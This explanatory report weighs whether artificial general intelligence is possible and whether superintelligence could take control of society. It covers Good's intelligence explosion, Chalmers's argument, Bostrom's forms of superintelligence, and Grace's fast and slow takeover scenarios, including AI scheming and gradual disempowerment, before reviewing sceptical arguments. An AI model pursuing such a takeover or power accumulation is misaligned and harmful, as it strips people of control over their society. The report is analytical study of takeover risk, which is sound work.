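# Whether general intelligence is possible, and whether intelligence alone would let an AI take over society

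## The two questions and the terms they use

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control of society and humans cannot take it back. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, predicted in a 1951 article that thinking machines would at some stage take control. Later writers who make this prediction usually reason that humans dominate other species because of what human brains can do, so machines with better minds than ours might come to dominate us.

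That comparison combines two questions: whether anyone can build a machine as intelligent as a human, or much more so, and whether that intelligence would give the machine power. Many people answer them differently. In his 2026 essay *2023*, the policy writer Dean Ball expects people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, probably within a decade, but thinks such a machine would fail to take over the world.

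### The argument in four premises

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across a very wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. With that term in hand, the argument for takeover goes as follows:

1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, is possible.
2. AGI leads to superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks, and perhaps leads there quickly.
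3. A superintelligence can gain control of society even if humans resist.
4. At least one superintelligence would try.

Anyone who accepts all four premises should expect a takeover unless something prevents it. But someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together about a 41 percent chance. The sections below test the first three premises and take the fourth as given.

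The reasoning behind premise 2 comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wanted such a machine built, and began the paper's abstract by claiming that human survival depends on building one early.

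In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turned Good's few lines into a formal argument with three steps. He argued that there will be human-level AI; that if so, there will be AI more intelligent than any human; and that if so, there will be AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each step holds only if no "defeater" (a disaster, a lack of will, or active prevention) stops it. Chalmers gave loose time scales of centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. The last step depends on his "proportionality thesis", that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

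Writers in this debate use two terms loosely, so this report defines them. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that accelerates, so that each gain comes sooner than the last. Chalmers used "intelligence explosion" more broadly, for any series of increasingly intelligent machines, whether or not the improvement speeds up.

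Chalmers's argument concludes that a superintelligence would exist, and a further premise is needed to conclude that it would take control. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) describes two versions of that premise ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). In the fast version, superhuman AI destroys humanity through extraordinary skill at designing technology or at scheming. In the slow version, AI systems gain power and resources over time because their greater intelligence makes both easier to get. Grace added that the fast version might not require AI far more intelligent than humans, since minds only slightly beyond ours may be able to come up with some highly destructive ideas. If so, premise 3 could be true of systems well short of the superintelligence in premise 2. Another possible outcome is gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose control by handing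 over functions step by step and AI has no resistance to overcome.

### Three definitions of intelligence

Premise 3 connects intelligence with control, and how strong a claim it is depends on what "intelligence" means. In *Universal Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They treated this ability as the result of reasoning, planning and learning from experience in humans, and quite different capacities might produce it in a machine.

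To make the definition exact, they took over a framework from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. An agent sends actions to an environment, and the environment returns observations and a reward. One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins after a correct guess. With fair coins the best policy is to guess one every time. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player notices after some rounds and changes the guess. An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward summed over every environment that a computer could simulate, with a weight on each:

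Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in it. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones. According to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), the highest possible score belongs to AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges that nobody can use the formula directly on a real system.

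"Intelligence brings power" almost follows from this definition. Power is the ability to determine what happens in society, through authority, money, force, access or other people's cooperation. Society is an environment, and controlling it is a possible goal, so other things being equal, an agent that achieves more goals in more environments than any human does will get its way more often. The claim doesn't follow completely, for two reasons. The score is a sum across environments, so an agent with a very high score could still do badly in a particular one, and the formula gives little weight to complicated environments such as human politics. The formula also compares agents that have the same actions available, whereas a prisoner and a president may be equally intelligent but have very different actions available.

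François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles for testing machine reasoning, defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. His full definition, which ARC Prize quotes, accounts for the system's built-in knowledge, how much experience it has had, and how hard it is to generalise from that experience to the new task. Skill alone does not count as intelligence, since a developer can produce it with enough prior knowledge or training data. Suppose two programs with the same built-in knowledge play chess equally well, one after a thousand practice games and the other after a hundred million. The first is far more intelligent in Chollet's sense. ARC Prize accordingly defines AGI as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans. This standard differs from the one in premise 1, because a system might match people at nearly every task but have needed vastly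 more data to get there.

Ball defines intelligence as the ability to extract patterns from observed data, which is close to Chollet's definition. A smarter observer finds patterns that fit the data better, or finds them sooner. Ball uses this definition to separate intelligence from knowledge, writing that Aristotle was surely the more intelligent of the two, but that Ball would do better on a physics test.

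By Chollet's definition of intelligence or Ball's, a system could be extremely intelligent and have no power. A fast learner still needs something to learn from, and a system that understands its situation perfectly may have no means of changing it. Whether it could use its understanding to gain money or allies is then an open factual question, and the answer depends a good deal on who opposes it.

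So the choice of definition affects which premises are hard to support. In Legg and Hutter's sense, premise 3 is easy to support, but it is hard to show that anyone can build a machine so good at achieving goals in a world full of people. In the other two senses, premises 1 and 2 may be easier to grant, but premise 3 needs its own evidence. An argument that uses one sense to support the early premises and another to support premise 3 has a logical gap.

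None of these definitions includes consciousness. The philosopher John Searle has argued that even a perfect emulation of a human brain might have no mind. Chalmers set that objection aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, since a system with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

### Three forms of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the takeover argument widely known with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises the three ways he thought a system could exceed us. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. Bostrom thought there was ample room for this because electronic components run about ten million times faster than neurons. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working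 together, and does best on work that can be split into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things other animals cannot.

The three would at first be good at different things. Bostrom argued that each could eventually build the others, so that in the long run all could accomplish the same tasks. Pollock's *Superintelligence*, a set of notes on Bostrom's book, quotes a passage suggesting that a loosely organised collective, however large, could not solve some problems unless it first raised its own intelligence. These problems have many interlocking parts and no intermediate steps that anyone can check separately. They may include some kinds of strategy.

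For premise 2, the first two forms matter most. A developer who had one human-level AI could copy it a million times or run it on faster chips, and might reach superintelligence this way without improving the quality of its thought. How far copying helps depends on how well the copies divide the labour. Large human organisations, for example, react more slowly than the people in them.

The economist E. Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research thinks that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the collective systems that people form together, according to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025). Bostrom's definition, as given on the EA Forum, excludes these systems because it requires performance that vastly outstrips "any current cognitive system", and human civilisation is a current system. The disagreement is partly about what the word means, but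 Weyl's view is relevant here because an AI seeking control would face institutions, which know and can do far more than any one person.

### Capability and power

Capability is what a system can do when it has a task and the means to carry it out. Power also depends on position. An AI might devise better trading strategies than any banker but have no account to trade with, while an official of modest talent can stop a construction project with a signature. People can also give a mediocre system authority over loans or prison sentences, and it then has power that it didn't gain through intelligence. "Superintelligence" refers only to capability.

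Chalmers finds the case for superintelligence fairly strong but left open whether it would bring control. Chalmers argued that people care about an intelligence explosion because they care about particular capacities, such as doing science, creating weapons, taking over the world or being happy, and that whether greater intelligence increases a capacity is a substantive question in each case. Chalmers thought the link more plausible for science than for happiness. Bostrom made a similar point about wisdom, arguing that an organisation able to run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology could still collapse because it misjudged a few very large risks.

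### Where sceptics leave the argument

Some sceptics reject premise 1, among them Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who argue that no one can model the human mind mathematically well enough to reproduce its intelligence in a computer. Others accept that AGI is possible but doubt that it would lead to an intelligence explosion. The computer engineer Jeff Hawkins has said that self-improving machines would run into limits on the size and speed of computers, and so would only reach the same end point somewhat sooner. Diminishing returns could also limit self-improvement. In an example from Chalmers, a 10 percent gain in intelligence yields a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Compounded indefinitely, those gains come to only about 21 percent.

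Ball is the clearest example of someone who rejects premise 3. Ball grants that the machine is superhuman, that it wants control, and that its makers built in no safeguards, but still predicts that it would fail, because a takeover involves too many steps that thinking cannot shorten.

Grace looked for gaps in the whole case, including the claim in premise 3 that superhuman AI could overpower humanity. Many of the gaps concern premise 4, which claims both that superhuman systems will pursue goals and that their goals will conflict with ours. The danger is clearest for a system that always does whatever best serves a single ranking of outcomes, since almost anything in the world could be of use to it. Grace pointed out that a system can be useful without working that way. An AI might forecast, plan and negotiate to make Walmart profitable but never look for ways to manipulate everybody's brains,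 because its designers gave it a different pattern of behaviour. Customers may well prefer such systems, as employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably. Grace presented these points as gaps that someone might still fill. Even if premise 4 is granted, the other premises remain open. Whether an AI could seize power also matters apart from the AI's own goals, since a human could order it to try.

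### What the evidence can settle

A sound proof that no machine can have general intelligence would end the argument at premise 1. A list of present failures cannot do that, since a machine that fails at a task this year may succeed at it next year. Philosophical arguments that AGI is possible don't establish when or how it could be built. Tests of AI systems are most useful for refuting claims that no machine will ever do some particular thing, because one success is enough. They are weaker evidence of generality because, as Chollet argues, a high score may reflect the training data more than an ability to handle something new.

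Growth models, which bear on premise 2, show what would follow if research became harder at a given rate, but they cannot establish that rate. Measurements of how much AI research is now done by AI can supply some of the missing numbers, but only for existing systems. The models' most dramatic results concern systems that nobody has built.

For premise 3, data on humans can show how strongly intelligence correlates with income or high office. But the range of human intelligence is narrow, and Chalmers warned that correlations within our species need not hold for artificial systems. Extrapolating from IQ is especially doubtful. As Legg and Hutter note, an IQ score only places a person relative to a larger group, so it is unclear what an IQ of 1,000, the figure in one of Ball's thought experiments, would mean. Experiments on persuasion, business and hacking test single components of a takeover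 under controlled conditions, and nobody can test them together against a society that fights back. The record of deployed AI can show people in the real world handing over control by consent, but the lack of a takeover so far is weak evidence about systems much more capable than those now in use.

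## Arguments that machines cannot reach general intelligence

Many people doubt that AGI will arrive soon. A much smaller group rejects premise 1, arguing that no computer can reach AGI, or that nobody can build such a computer in a realistic amount of time. They draw on mathematical logic, the theory of complex systems, computational complexity, and the philosophy of the body.

### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

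In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that a theorem of logic proves that minds are not machines. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements, stated precisely enough that a machine can check any proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic fails to prove some true statement of arithmetic.

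Gödel coded statements and proofs as numbers, so that facts about proofs become facts about numbers. For any such system S, he could then construct an arithmetical statement G that is true exactly when S has no proof of G. If S proved G, a proof of G would exist, and G would be false. S can verify that a given proof exists, so it would also prove the negation of G and be inconsistent. Therefore, if S is consistent, it has no proof of G, and G is true.

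Lucas and Penrose reasoned from this roughly as follows:

1. Any computer that proves theorems corresponds to some formal system S.
2. If S is consistent, it cannot prove its own statement G.
3. A human mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can do something that the computer cannot, whichever computer we choose.

The usual objection is to the third step, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam made it in 1960, before Lucas's article appeared. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* S is consistent, then G is true, and S can prove that conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that S is consistent. That may be easy when S is a simple system. But if S corresponds to the mathematician's own mind, it contains everything this person would ever accept as proved, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that it contains no contradiction. The logician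 Gottlob Frege thought his axioms for arithmetic were evident until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them in 1902.

Formal systems have the same limitation, since Gödel's second theorem implies that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists a related result, Löb's theorem, which in the paper's informal wording means that a consistent formal system cannot in general prove its own soundness. If human minds were formal systems, we would expect humans to be unable to establish their own consistency, which seems to be the case.

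Lucas replied that human inconsistencies are slips, which we correct when someone points them out, whereas an inconsistent formal system proves every statement. Penrose likewise set aside individual errors and considered what mathematicians accept after careful reflection. He also offered a newer version of the argument, in which assuming that we know we are a particular sound system leads to a contradiction. In a 1995 review of *Shadows of the Mind*, Chalmers answered that assuming we can know we are sound produces the contradiction whether or not we are machines, so that is the assumption to give up. A computer can also correct its slips, and Turing had already remarked in a 1947 lecture that such theorems put no limit on the intelligence of a machine that is not expected to be infallible.

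Even if the argument worked, it would rule out less than it seems to. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory of Computation*, notes that Penrose allows that human thought could be a kind of computation that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) could not carry out. An engineer who understood the physics behind it might then build a device that used it. An AGI also does not need to recognise its own Gödel statement. AI systems solved major open problems in mathematics in 2026, as 25 Fields medallists acknowledged in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, even though Gödel's theorem applies to those systems as much as to any other computer.

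### Complex systems and the limits of mathematics

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith need no unknown physics for their argument. They are strict materialists who think that the mind is part of nature, and that most of nature is beyond the reach of mathematical modelling. They set this out in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, first published in 2022, with a second edition in 2025. The computer scientist William Rapaport, who taught at the same university as Smith, reconstructed their reasoning in a reply, and in condensed form it goes like this:

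1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
2. Such an emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
3. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
4. Nobody can construct an adequate predictive model of a complex system.
5. So AGI is impossible, and superintelligence with it.

"Complex" is a technical term here. Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. A machine may have a million parts and still be a logic system. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, list the properties that make a system complex. The explanations added here are brief glosses:

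- evolutionary character: the system and its parts change over time
- dependent interactions: the parts affect one another, so studying them separately and adding up the results does not work
- force overlay: several physical forces act at once
- non-equilibrium dynamics: energy keeps flowing through the system and it never settles
- context dependence: the same part behaves differently in different surroundings
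- no stable phase space: the set of possible states itself changes, so a modeller cannot fix the variables in advance

The formal core of Landgrebe and Smith's argument is a further property, non-ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. In a non-ergodic process the two averages can differ, and what happens to one case depends on its starting point and history. They borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters, in which a gambler's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. Averaged over many gamblers, wealth grows by 5 percent a round. But a single gambler who wins half the time loses about 5 percent a round, because a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After a hundred rounds, gamblers who each began with $100 would have an average of about $13,000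 because of a few enormous winners, while the typical gambler would have about 50 cents.

Developers train a machine learning system to make few errors on a sample of data. Good performance on the sample guarantees good performance later only if the later data come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this condition never holds for data on human intelligence and its surroundings, because both are non-ergodic.

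Landgrebe and Smith's gambling game is non-ergodic, yet a few lines of arithmetic describe it completely, so non-ergodicity alone does not put a system beyond mathematics. They acknowledge that the example does not carry over to real complex systems, which they think lack such regular patterns. Their claim that mathematics cannot handle those systems must then rest on the systems' other properties. The lack of a guarantee also does not prove failure. A doctor's training mostly fits next year's patients, though nobody can guarantee that it will.

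### Rapaport's objection

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2024) objects that "cannot" in the fourth step could mean either that no mathematical method known today can model complex systems (the "epistemic cannot") or that no such method could exist (the "logical cannot"). The conclusion follows only from the second meaning, which Landgrebe and Smith say they intend. They compare their thesis to Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. But that proof derives a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists. Rapaport finds nothing comparable in their book, only a long review of existing methods and their failures.

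Landgrebe and Smith accept that mathematicians will discover new types of mathematical model, but say that modelling complex systems would take a revolution greater than the invention of calculus. They cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out such a revolution. Rapaport replies that people living before Newton and Leibniz could not have imagined calculus either.

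Rapaport's other objection is to the first step. Emulating something means reproducing its inner workings in detail, while simulating it may require only that the results match. Most AI researchers want the results. Human intelligence also covers a range, and a machine only has to fall somewhere within it. Rapaport adds that every model leaves things out, including people's mental models of the world. A mind that tried to take in everything would be too overwhelmed to act. People manage in a complex world with partial and partly mistaken models, so he sees no reason why a machine would need a perfect one.

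Driving is a useful test of this disagreement. Landgrebe and Smith wrote that self-driving cars need reliability that only mathematical proof provides, and that no one can attain it where complex systems are involved. Rapaport answered that such cars need only be about as safe as human drivers. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that Waymo's driverless cars had covered more than 270 million miles by June 2026, with 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, though no one had proved them safe mathematically. In the same month as that report, California barred the cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure. Landgrebe and Smith have this sort of unfamiliar situation in mind, but it didn't make the cars more dangerous than people overall.

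Part of Landgrebe and Smith's 2026 paper bears on the question of partial models, though it does not cite Rapaport. They grant that large language models are workable partial models, for example of most syntax, but deny that anyone can assemble general intelligence from partial models, because the behaviour of a complex system depends on the whole system working. As evidence they cite psychoactive drugs and brain diseases, where a partial disturbance is enough to impair thought. This shows that human brains tolerate some kinds of interference badly, but it is weak evidence about a machine with a different design, just as a bird's inability to fly with a damaged wing is weak evidence about aeroplanes.

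In 2024 Rapaport thought that language models only appeared to understand, and that AGI would require combining them with explicit reasoning about common sense. He also remarked that a machine that failed to understand a pun might still rule the world, which bears on premise 3. So even a sound argument that machines will always lack some part of human intelligence would not show that they could never take control.

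### The reply from physics

A common reply to claims that machines cannot reach general intelligence is that the brain is a physical object and computers can simulate physical objects, so a computer could do whatever a brain does. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) respond to this argument in detail. They take its strongest version to rest on the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985 and which states that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every physical system of finite size. Deutsch had quantum computers in mind, since an ordinary computer could not meet his standard for quantum systems.

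They reply first that the principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. Second, and more important, they argue that the simulation would need inputs that no one can get. Simulating a brain from physical laws would require specifying the forces among roughly 10^26 interacting particles, their exact initial states, and the surroundings with which the brain keeps exchanging energy and information. Third, they say that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only a single history of a non-ergodic system and would not be a predictive model of an open environment.

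The second reply is convincing against anyone who plans to build AGI by copying a brain particle by particle. But Landgrebe and Smith concede that they do not regard the dynamics of a complex system as uncomputable once known. They argue instead that the necessary models cannot be obtained in practice. This is close to the most that Rapaport said their argument could show, and it is weaker than the mathematical impossibility they claim. The third reply seems mistaken about what a simulation would have to do. A living person is also a single history of a non-ergodic system, and has no predictive model of the whole environment. If a simulated brain responded to new events as the original would, it would be as intelligent as the original.

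Defenders of neural networks also cite the universal approximation theorems, which show that a large enough network can come as close as one likes to any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. If intelligent behaviour is such a function, then some network produces it. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorems don't show that training will ever find that network, that real situations don't stay within a fixed range, and that there may be no stable function to approximate. The first point is right, and most AI researchers would agree with it. Researchers have to train a network to learn whether training finds a good one.

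### The reply from benchmark results

Landgrebe and Smith argue that AI systems' scores on standard tests are poor evidence of general ability. Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real software problems, and SWE-bench Verified, a smaller version whose problems humans had checked. Leading systems scored near 80 percent on the smaller version, but in February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting these scores. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model failed to solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions, which strongly suggests that those solutions had been in the training data.

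When a successor test that used private code was released in 2025, leading models scored only about 23 percent on it, while comparable models scored above 70 percent on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith note that the newer tasks were also longer and harder, so contamination explains only part of the gap. They also point out that when researchers hid the wrong options in multiple-choice questions, some commercial models could guess them, and that some companies privately tried many versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published only the best result. They see all this as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

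Some of this evidence works against their argument. Many of the flaws OpenAI found were tests that rejected correct solutions, which made the models look worse than they were. Leaked answers had the opposite effect, and the audit does not show which effect was larger.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that no machine will ever reach AGI, and they accept that flaws in particular benchmarks cannot prove this. It is less clear whether any test result would count against their thesis. They would trust tests that are continuously renewed, resist special preparation, and use material that developers have kept out of training. They predict that machines will fail such tests because they cannot handle sequences absent from their training data. A system that kept passing would seem to refute that prediction. But they are also confident that no one can design a test that detects whether a machine reliably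 handles unfamiliar sequences without the test becoming a target for developers. Anyone who accepts both claims could take a machine's failure as proof of the thesis and its success as proof that the test was bad. There is already evidence against the prediction, because machines have solved mathematical problems that no one had solved before, and those answers were not in any training data.

### Learning human behaviour from data

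The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues make a more precise argument. They accept, at least for the sake of argument, that human thought is a form of computation, and so that AGI is possible in principle. But *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that creating AGI by learning from data is "intractable".

A problem is tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For example, if the time grows with the square of the size, doubling the size quadruples the time, which is usually manageable. Without a polynomial-time method, the time needed can quickly become too long for any computer as the problem grows.

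Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI under ideal conditions. The data have no errors. Dr. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Each item of data is a pair: a situation *s* that a human might face and a behaviour *b* that a human might show in it. The pairs come from a probability distribution D. The task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that with non-negligible probability the search ends in success, where success means:

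Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that humans might show in situation *s*, so |B_s|/|B| is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. ε(n) is a small margin that may shrink, though not too fast, as *n*, the length of the situations in bits, grows. If a thousand behaviours are possible and ten are human-like, random choice succeeds 1 percent of the time, and Dr. Ingenia's program has to do only slightly better. Van Rooij and colleagues chose this very low standard on purpose. They argue that if even this task is intractable, the real one must be harder.

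The proof works by reduction, which means showing that a fast method for one problem would give a fast method for another that is already known to be hard. The hard problem here is called Perfect-vs-Chance. The task is to examine sample pairs (x, y), where x is a string of bits and y is a single bit, and decide which of two cases holds. In the first, some efficient program of limited length predicts y from x every time. In the second, no program of that length predicts y noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to hold. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

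If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method that always succeeded, Dr. Ingenia could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Dr. Ingenia would feed it the problem's pairs, treating each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, run it several times, test each resulting program on fresh samples, and keep the best. If the best program beat chance by a clear margin, a perfect program must exist, because in the other case no program can do that. If none did, then almost certainly no good program exists. Since Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, no such learning method can exist.

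Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AGI will not arrive in the next few decades, and that current AI systems are "decoys" that look human-like only in lenient tests. They also reject building the mind piece by piece. If engineers could make and assemble the pieces quickly, they could make the whole quickly, which the theorem rules out.

### Guerzhoy's objection

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy accepts that the argument identifies an intractable problem, but not that the problem is learning human behaviour. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he points out that the argument uses D in two ways. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the explanation, but in the proof it can be any distribution from which a fast procedure can draw samples. The reduction needs the second meaning, because the pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance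 have nothing to do with people. The theorem therefore rules out a method that learns *every* such distribution, but leaves open whether some method can learn the particular one that humans generate.

To show that this matters, Guerzhoy replaces "human-like behaviour" with other learning tasks and leaves the mathematics unchanged. The proof would then imply that no one can train a computer to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known image collection, though researchers did so in 2012. It would also imply that a computer cannot learn the trivial task of telling whether a picture's average brightness is above or below a given value.

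Human behaviour has a lot of structure. For example, sentences follow grammar, and chess players make legal moves. A learning method with suitable built-in tendencies can exploit this structure even if it would fail on arbitrary data. A method can be good at the problems that actually occur even though, as the No Free Lunch theorem implies, no method is best across all possible problems. Guerzhoy claims only that no one has proved human behaviour unlearnable, not that it is known to be learnable.

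According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has responded by stressing that the proof covers only distributions that a fast procedure can sample. This restriction makes sense if human brains are efficient computers, but it still allows many outputs that no human would produce, such as those of cryptographic functions designed to be unpredictable. A better defence might be that people can follow almost any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour includes some of these hard cases. Guerzhoy doubts that this rescues the proof. Learning may become much easier if the data include the written steps. Without them, the task becomes unnatural, like predicting coded messages without ever seeing the key, and failure would be weak evidence about general intelligence.

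Another gap between the theorem and AGI is that the theorem's standard is behaviour that a human might show. A machine that instantly multiplied two twenty-digit numbers would fail that standard, since no human does this, but it would be no less capable. An AGI could match people's performance while behaving nothing like them.

It is also hard to believe that current systems fail even the theorem's low standard, since language models predict the next word of human writing far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues could correctly answer that the theorem is about what happens as situations grow longer and more complicated. But the theorem does not specify the length at which the difficulty begins, so it does not support any particular date for AGI.

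### Worst cases and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Guerzhoy's objection reflects a general limit on results of this kind, which is that NP-hardness describes the worst case. On the usual assumptions, no fast method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem, but many instances may still be easy. The standard example is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions on true-or-false variables can all be met at once. The problem is NP-hard when each condition involves three variables (3-SAT), but a fast method always works when each involves only two. Showing that a particular instance is hard requires examining that instance, and nobody has done this for human behaviour.

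Until 2026 many computer scientists also accepted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how an OpenAI system refuted it in October 2026 with a computer-checked proof, and how other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than the number of variables, *n*.

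The refutation does not affect the proof by van Rooij and colleagues, which relies on NP-hardness, because the new algorithms do not run in polynomial time. It does weaken the step from "intractable" to claims about how many resources are needed. Van Rooij and colleagues wrote that scaling up to situations of human complexity would necessarily take an "astronomical" amount of resources. NP-hardness alone does not determine how steeply the required resources rise. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a standard assumption for filling that gap, and the claim now needs a different one.

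The practical difference could still be small. If the exponent grew with the square root of *n*, for example, a problem with 10,000 variables would take about 2^100 steps instead of 2^10,000. A computer doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years.

The larger assumption is that P does not equal NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are easy to check cannot be solved quickly. The question was still open in December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Dual proofs of the longstanding "VP versus VNP" conjecture*. If P equalled NP, the intractability result would no longer hold. A proof that they differ, if extended to methods that use randomness, would make the result unconditional. But Guerzhoy's objection would still apply, because the theorem would still be about arbitrary data, so settling P versus NP would not show that AGI is out of reach.

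In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures with human-level language, so if producing them is intractable, either P equals NP or an exponentially unlikely event took place. This inference seems hasty, since evolution did not learn from samples of human behaviour and so may have solved a different and easier problem. But that possibility does not help van Rooij and colleagues much, because if there is an easier way to reach general intelligence, engineers might find one too.

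### Dreyfus and embodied skill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the best-known critic of AI in its early decades. He began with *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, and expanded it into the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Most AI researchers at that time wrote programs that applied explicit rules to symbols. Dreyfus drew on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty to argue that human intelligence works quite differently:

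1. Intelligent behaviour depends on a background of practical skill, which people acquire by having bodies and needs and by growing up among others.
2. No one can fully spell out this skill as facts and rules.
3. A computer can work only with facts and rules that someone has spelled out.
4. So a computer cannot have general intelligence.

An experienced driver sees when a situation calls for braking, without consulting rules. Any rule for when to brake would need further rules about when to apply it, and those would need more rules. Dreyfus thought people escape this regress because their bodies and concerns already make some features of a situation stand out as important.

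The first two steps have held up well. Attempts to write down common sense by hand, such as the Cyc project that began in 1984, did not lead to general intelligence. The third step has not held up, because developers train neural networks on examples instead of spelling out the rules. In the introduction to a 1992 edition of his book, retitled *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus accepted that neural networks escaped his original objection. He doubted, however, that they would generalise as people do unless they shared something like our bodies and needs. Language models have since learned a good deal of common sense from text without having such bodies or needs.

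Landgrebe and Smith have revived part of the argument. In the new edition of their book, they discuss "practical intelligence", an unconscious ability that they regard as the basis of all other intelligence. They say that no machine can acquire it because suitable training data could never exist. Text does leave out much of this ability. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, can't explain how they do it. But cameras and sensors can record movement, and robots can practise and learn from their own mistakes, so the claim that suitable data could never exist may be too strong. Driverless cars already have one such skill. A machine that could go into an unfamiliar house and cook, clean and repair things there would be a much harder test of Dreyfus's view.

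## Whether "general intelligence" is a coherent idea

Landgrebe and Smith, like van Rooij and colleagues, think that people have general intelligence but that no one will manage to build it. Other critics deny that even people have it. They think no possible system is general, so "artificial general intelligence" is a confused name for a goal. The best-known of these critics is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist when he made the argument on a podcast in December 2025. Fast Company (2025) quotes him as calling the generality of human minds "simply an illusion". He argued that people seem general to themselves because they never notice the problems they can't conceive of. He said that many mathematical arguments support this, and a later paper he co-authored relies on one of them, the No Free Lunch theorem.

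### The No Free Lunch theorem

"No Free Lunch" refers to a family of theorems. David Wolpert published the theorem for learning from examples in 1996, and he and William Macready published a companion theorem for search in 1997. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) summarizes both as showing that all algorithms perform equally well if every possible problem is equally likely.

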